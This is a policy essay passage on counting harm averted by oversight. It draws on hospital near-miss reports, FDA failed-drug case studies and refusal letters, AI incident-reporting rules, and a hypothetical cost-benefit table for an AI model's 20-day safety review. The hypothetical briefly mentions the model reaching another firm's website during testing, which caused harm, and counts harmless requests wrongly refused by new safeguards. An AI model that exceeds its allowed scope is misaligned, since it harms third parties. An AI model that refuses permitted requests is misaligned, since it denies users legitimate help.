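Near-miss reports are a good source of lessons but a poor count of averted harm. Suppose a hospital's checks catch 200 drug errors every year. Staff report 20 of them one year and 60 the next, after a new manager promises not to punish anyone. The number of reports triples even though the checks caught the same number of errors. Reports also include near misses that ended well by luck and errors that would have been harmless anyway. To estimate averted harm from reports, an analyst would have to keep only the errors that a check caught and judge how many of those would have hurt a patient.

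AI has nothing comparable to aviation's system yet. By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting rules specific to general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. They think one system can rarely serve both learning and punishment, because people won't volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them. They suggest that governments may need several systems.

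In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains why companies write down so little. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and had hoped companies would contribute to a shared record. But someone who sues a company can demand its internal documents, and a frank account of what went wrong would help their case. McGregor suggests that companies collect incidents privately and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. McGregor thinks governments should start with security incidents, where they already have experience. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of incident and set a path towards federal reporting.

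Collecting incident reports privately could make products safer, but it would leave the public with as little evidence as before. Even a complete incident system would miss the faults that a developer fixes before release. Wei and Heim call a dangerous condition in the model itself an "issue", which leads to an incident only after the model interacts with the outside world. A developer would therefore need to list issues separately.

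### The FDA's 22 failed products

An overseer can also publish the files on what it stopped. In January 2017 the FDA did something like this in *22 Case Studies*, which describes drugs, vaccines and medical devices that looked promising in a phase 2 trial, which typically involves a few hundred patients, and then disappointed in a larger and longer phase 3 trial. Fourteen turned out not to work, one was unsafe, and seven were both ineffective and unsafe.

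| Drug | Promising early result | Result of the later trials |
|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, for heart disease | Better cholesterol levels | 25% more major heart problems and 58% more deaths than with a placebo |
| Semagacestat, for Alzheimer's disease | Less of a suspect protein in the blood | Worse thinking and daily functioning, and at least twice the risk of skin cancer |
| Figitumumab, for lung cancer | More patients seemed to respond | No gain in survival, and treatment-related deaths of 5% against 1% in one trial |

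These files are unusually strong evidence because every large trial had a comparison group. The torcetrapib trial involved more than 15,000 people, and its organisers stopped it three years early. Pfizer had reportedly spent over $800 million on the drug, and an executive had said it might be among the most important developments of a generation. Figitumumab's early result was partly a mistake. Pfizer retracted the article after finding that some patients counted as responding had no confirmed tumour shrinkage.

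The FDA credits the large trials with protecting patients who weren't in them from useless or dangerous products. That seems right, but thousands of people in the torcetrapib trial took the drug, and some were injured before the trial showed it was dangerous. The credit belongs to the requirement for a large trial, not to the FDA staff who read applications. The requirement may not deserve all of it, because Pfizer might have run the trial anyway to persuade doctors and insurers.

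The collection can't show how often such trials avert harm. FDA staff chose the cases from a much larger pool to illustrate a range of products, and the agency says it did not measure success rates. A complete collection would be hard to assemble. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* found that roughly half of the drugs entering late-stage trials fail, mostly over safety or effectiveness, and that the results of most failures never appear in scientific journals. The FDA's collection also includes none of the drugs that passed, for which the large trial made patients wait for something that worked.

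### Publishing the letters of refusal

When the FDA won't approve a drug application in its current form, it sends the company a *complete response letter*. FDA's *Complete Response Letters* explains that the letter describes the specific faults and may recommend fixes. For years the agency treated these letters as confidential. In July 2025, it published more than 200 of them, dating from 2020 to 2024. That September, it added 89 more and promised to release future letters promptly, with trade secrets blacked out.

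Companies told the public little about why the FDA had turned down their drugs. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 of the agency's letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases mentioned only 93 of the 687 reasons the agency had given, or about 14 percent, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *An Incomplete Response*. Companies disclose even less when the FDA declines to review an application at all. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies had announced 16 of 103 such refusals and 5 percent of the reasons, although most of the reasons were scientific. An investor or patient would therefore hear that a drug was delayed but seldom learn of any danger behind the delay.

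The FDA says in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) that publishing drug rejection letters will help correct what some see as a "historical imbalance" in what the public learns. But the agency suspended the policy in April 2026 after a law firm filed a petition for an unnamed drug company, then posted 14 letters in July, as Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026) reports. In November, Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reported an apparent second pause, along with the shelving of the national priority vouchers for fast reviews.

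There are serious arguments against publishing the FDA's letters about unapproved drugs. Eva Temkin, a lawyer, says that doing so breaks the agency's own regulations (quoted in RAPS, *Expert: FDA’s real-time release of CRLs may violate law, hinder discussion with sponsors*). Companies may also speak less freely with reviewers if they expect the exchange to become public. On the other side, *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) quotes a researcher who values failed applications as "sources of knowledge" and wants the agency to improve its disclosures.

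An FDA refusal letter gives the reasons for rejecting a drug, which might be a factory's paperwork or a sign of liver damage, but it doesn't estimate the harm averted. Researchers could find evidence of both averted harm and needless delay by tracking each drug after its letter. Some companies will abandon the drug. Others will fix a real fault and win approval later, and in those cases the letter probably protected someone. If the FDA eventually approves a drug without any important change or new evidence, the first refusal probably delayed it needlessly.

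### Estimates from a model

When a trial is impossible and there are too few cases to compare, analysts estimate how many people the stopped action would have reached, how likely each was to be harmed, and how bad the harm would have been, then multiply the three estimates.

Torcetrapib shows how averted harms can be estimated and how much the estimate depends on its assumptions. Suppose a million Americans with heart disease had taken the drug, and 1 percent of them would have died each year without it. A 58 percent increase in deaths would mean 5,800 extra deaths a year. If only 200,000 had taken it, the figure would be 1,160. The total also depends on how many years doctors would have needed to notice the increase, and on whether the risk would have been the same for ordinary patients as for those in the trial.

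Levine told Congress that workplace inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. The trial behind that claim is strong, but it covered a few hundred workplaces in one state, and the national total is a modelled estimate extrapolated from those results.

Experts can supply estimates where records lack outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns predictions of whether patients will recover neurologically. For some patients, a treatment decision made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered, so the study used experts' guesses. It evaluated these cases separately from those with known outcomes. A report on averted harm could also separate estimated outcomes from known ones, so that readers can see how much of the total is guesswork.

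### Would overseers inflate their own successes?

An office that reports how much harm it has averted is evaluating its own work. Defenders of regulatory budgets already distrust agencies' estimates of benefits for this reason, and averted harm is even easier to exaggerate because there is no accident to examine. The FDA, for example, chose its 22 cases itself, and BioPharma Dive pointed out that they appeared while several critics of its approval standards were reportedly in the running to lead it. The cases are real, but the agency was under threat and had an obvious reason to publish them.

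An outside estimator would help, provided that neither the overseer nor the applicant can choose the estimator or withhold its next contract. Similarly, NASA runs aviation's reporting system and has no stake in whether the regulator looks good. Planted faults are the hardest evidence to inflate, because an outsider knows the right answers before the review begins. Expert panel estimates are the easiest to inflate, so they need the most scrutiny.

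The estimator should also publish a range and the assumptions behind both ends. When EPA found its health estimates too uncertain, it could have widened the range instead of dropping the estimates. Someone who wants a large number can still raise both ends, but critics can recalculate the result from the published assumptions.

A report that counts the harm done by delay is harder to use as an advertisement. The estimator would have to apply the same standard of evidence to harms caused and harms averted, counting modelled deaths from both late drugs and bad drugs or counting neither. An overseer who wants credit for averting speculative disasters would also have to accept blame for speculative harm from delays. Such a report would address the complaint of the FDA's critics that patients who die waiting never appear in any record.

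With these protections, the objection is much weaker against a full report, though it is still a good argument against a bare count written by the overseer. The remaining problem is expense. A panel of experts is worth paying for when reviewing a new drug or a frontier AI model. It would be absurd for a survey of sleeping habits, where an ethics board could learn enough from an occasional batch of mock proposals.

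### A two-sided report on one AI model

In a hypothetical case, a developer's safety review delays a new model by 20 days after everything else is ready. The reviewers find six serious faults, and engineers fix them. The table gives invented figures, in millions of dollars, for the delay and the first year after release.

| Line | Low | Central | High | Who supplies the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
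| Staff and computing | 8 | 8 | 8 | The company's accounts |
| Users' loss from the 20-day wait | 10 | 20 | 40 | Outside economists |
| Harmless requests refused by new safeguards | 2 | 5 | 10 | Outside readers of a random sample |
| Harm done during testing | 1 | 1 | 1 | The incident log |
| **Total cost** | 21 | 34 | 59 | |
| Harm averted by fixing four faults | 15 | 90 | 400 | An outside panel |
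| **Averted harm minus cost** | −44 | 56 | 379 | |

The economists estimate that a day's access to the new model instead of the old one is worth $500,000 to $2 million to all users combined. The report mentions the $30 million in sales that the company lost during the wait but leaves it out of the total, because most of those sales went to rivals. The refused requests are false stops that continue after the review ends. The harm during testing is the cost of cleaning up after the model reached another firm's website.

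Only four of the six faults count towards averted harm, because the company's engineers had already found the other two in ordinary testing. One of the four would have helped intruders break into business networks. The panel thinks that 50 to 500 intruders would have used it before the company noticed, that 10 to 20 percent would have succeeded only because of the model, and that each success would have cost the victim $1 million to $2 million. Multiplying these ranges gives $5 million to $200 million in averted harm. The other three faults add $10 million to $200 million.

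The net benefit ranges from a loss of $44 million to a gain of $379 million. The lowest figure combines the least averted harm with the highest cost, and the highest does the reverse, so the true figure probably lies well inside the range. A reader can see that the review was probably, but not certainly, worthwhile.

Some lines don't belong in a dollar total:

- **Planted faults caught:** 30 of 40, or 75 percent.
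- **Serious faults probably missed:** about 2, with a range of 1 to 4. If the reviewers catch 75 percent of real faults, the 6 they found imply that the model had about 8.
- **When reviewers found the faults:** days 1, 2, 4, 5, 9 and 14.
- **Risk of a catastrophe:** the panel thinks the fixes cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by somewhere between zero and 1 in 1,000. That is worth up to $100 million on average, but the panel has too little evidence to add it.

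The dates could justify a shorter review. Reviewers found nothing serious in the last six days, which cost users about $6 million. One release is too little evidence for a cut, but the developer would have a good reason to stop sooner next time if the planted faults also showed that reviewers rarely catch anything after the second week. However, the estimate of missed faults suggests that the review needs to catch more, perhaps through different tests instead of more days.

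A cost-only report on the same review would list 20 days, $8 million and the number of refused requests. It would be accurate, but a manager reading it could not tell whether the review had found six faults or none. The public version of the fuller report could describe the faults only in general terms, since the details might help attackers.

### Reporting neither side, or protecting the budget

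An easier remedy is to stop reporting costs, which takes no effort and gives no one a reason to invent numbers. In Leaver's model of reputation, reporting nothing can be better than reporting a one-sided record. But applicants have a fair claim to know how long they will wait, and an office that published no figures could waste years of their time unnoticed. Costs would also be hard to hide inside an AI company, where managers see the computing bill and know the planned launch date even without a report, so they would still have a cost and no benefit to compare it with.

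Managers could instead keep the figures but protect the procedure's budget from yearly review. A developer might promise to spend a fixed share of its computing power on monitoring for five years, regardless of the annual record. This addresses erosion because managers could no longer use a quiet year to justify a cut. In the earlier chemical plant example, the second engineer's check costs $1 million a year. Protecting it for five years wastes $5 million if it does nothing, but dropping it for five years costs $17.5 million on average if it works, even after counting the money saved.

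A fixed budget protects useless checks as well as useful ones, and years without incidents don't show which are which. It can also become too small if the thing under review gets more dangerous, and it doesn't stop a tired reviewer from skimming.

A two-sided report works best where harms are fairly common or testers can plant realistic faults. Where the harm is a rare catastrophe, the estimates will be too imprecise to justify next year's spending, and a protected budget seems safer. The developer could also combine the two by fixing the budget for five years, planting faults throughout, and using the results to decide whether to renew it.

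### Does better reporting change behaviour?

The evidence is thin. No known study has given some overseers a report of both costs and benefits and others a report of costs alone, then compared how the two groups worked.

The workplace trial shows that inspections can change what employers do, but the inspectors visited in person and could impose penalties, so it isn't a test of reporting. McGregor credits aviation's safety record to its habit of studying every failure. That habit probably helped, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed. The surgical checklist gives a reason for doubt, because in hospitals that had to record the check, staff often ticked the boxes while the team stayed silent.

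So far there is only a forecast of what publishing the FDA's letters will do. The law firm Debevoise expects companies to be more careful about what they tell investors, because anyone can now compare a press release with the letter, and a misleading release could lead to a lawsuit (*FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")*, 2026). That is plausible, but it concerns the companies, and the FDA's reviewers may behave as they did before.

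The interruptions to the policy would allow a rough test. Researchers could repeat the 2015 comparison of letters with press releases for the months when companies expected publication and for the months when the FDA had suspended it. If companies disclosed many more of the FDA's reasons when they expected publication, publication was probably the cause. To learn whether it affected reviewers, researchers could check whether the letters became more specific, or whether refusals became more or less common. The FDA's July 2026 release after the first pause contained only 14 letters, so a study of these months could detect only a large change.
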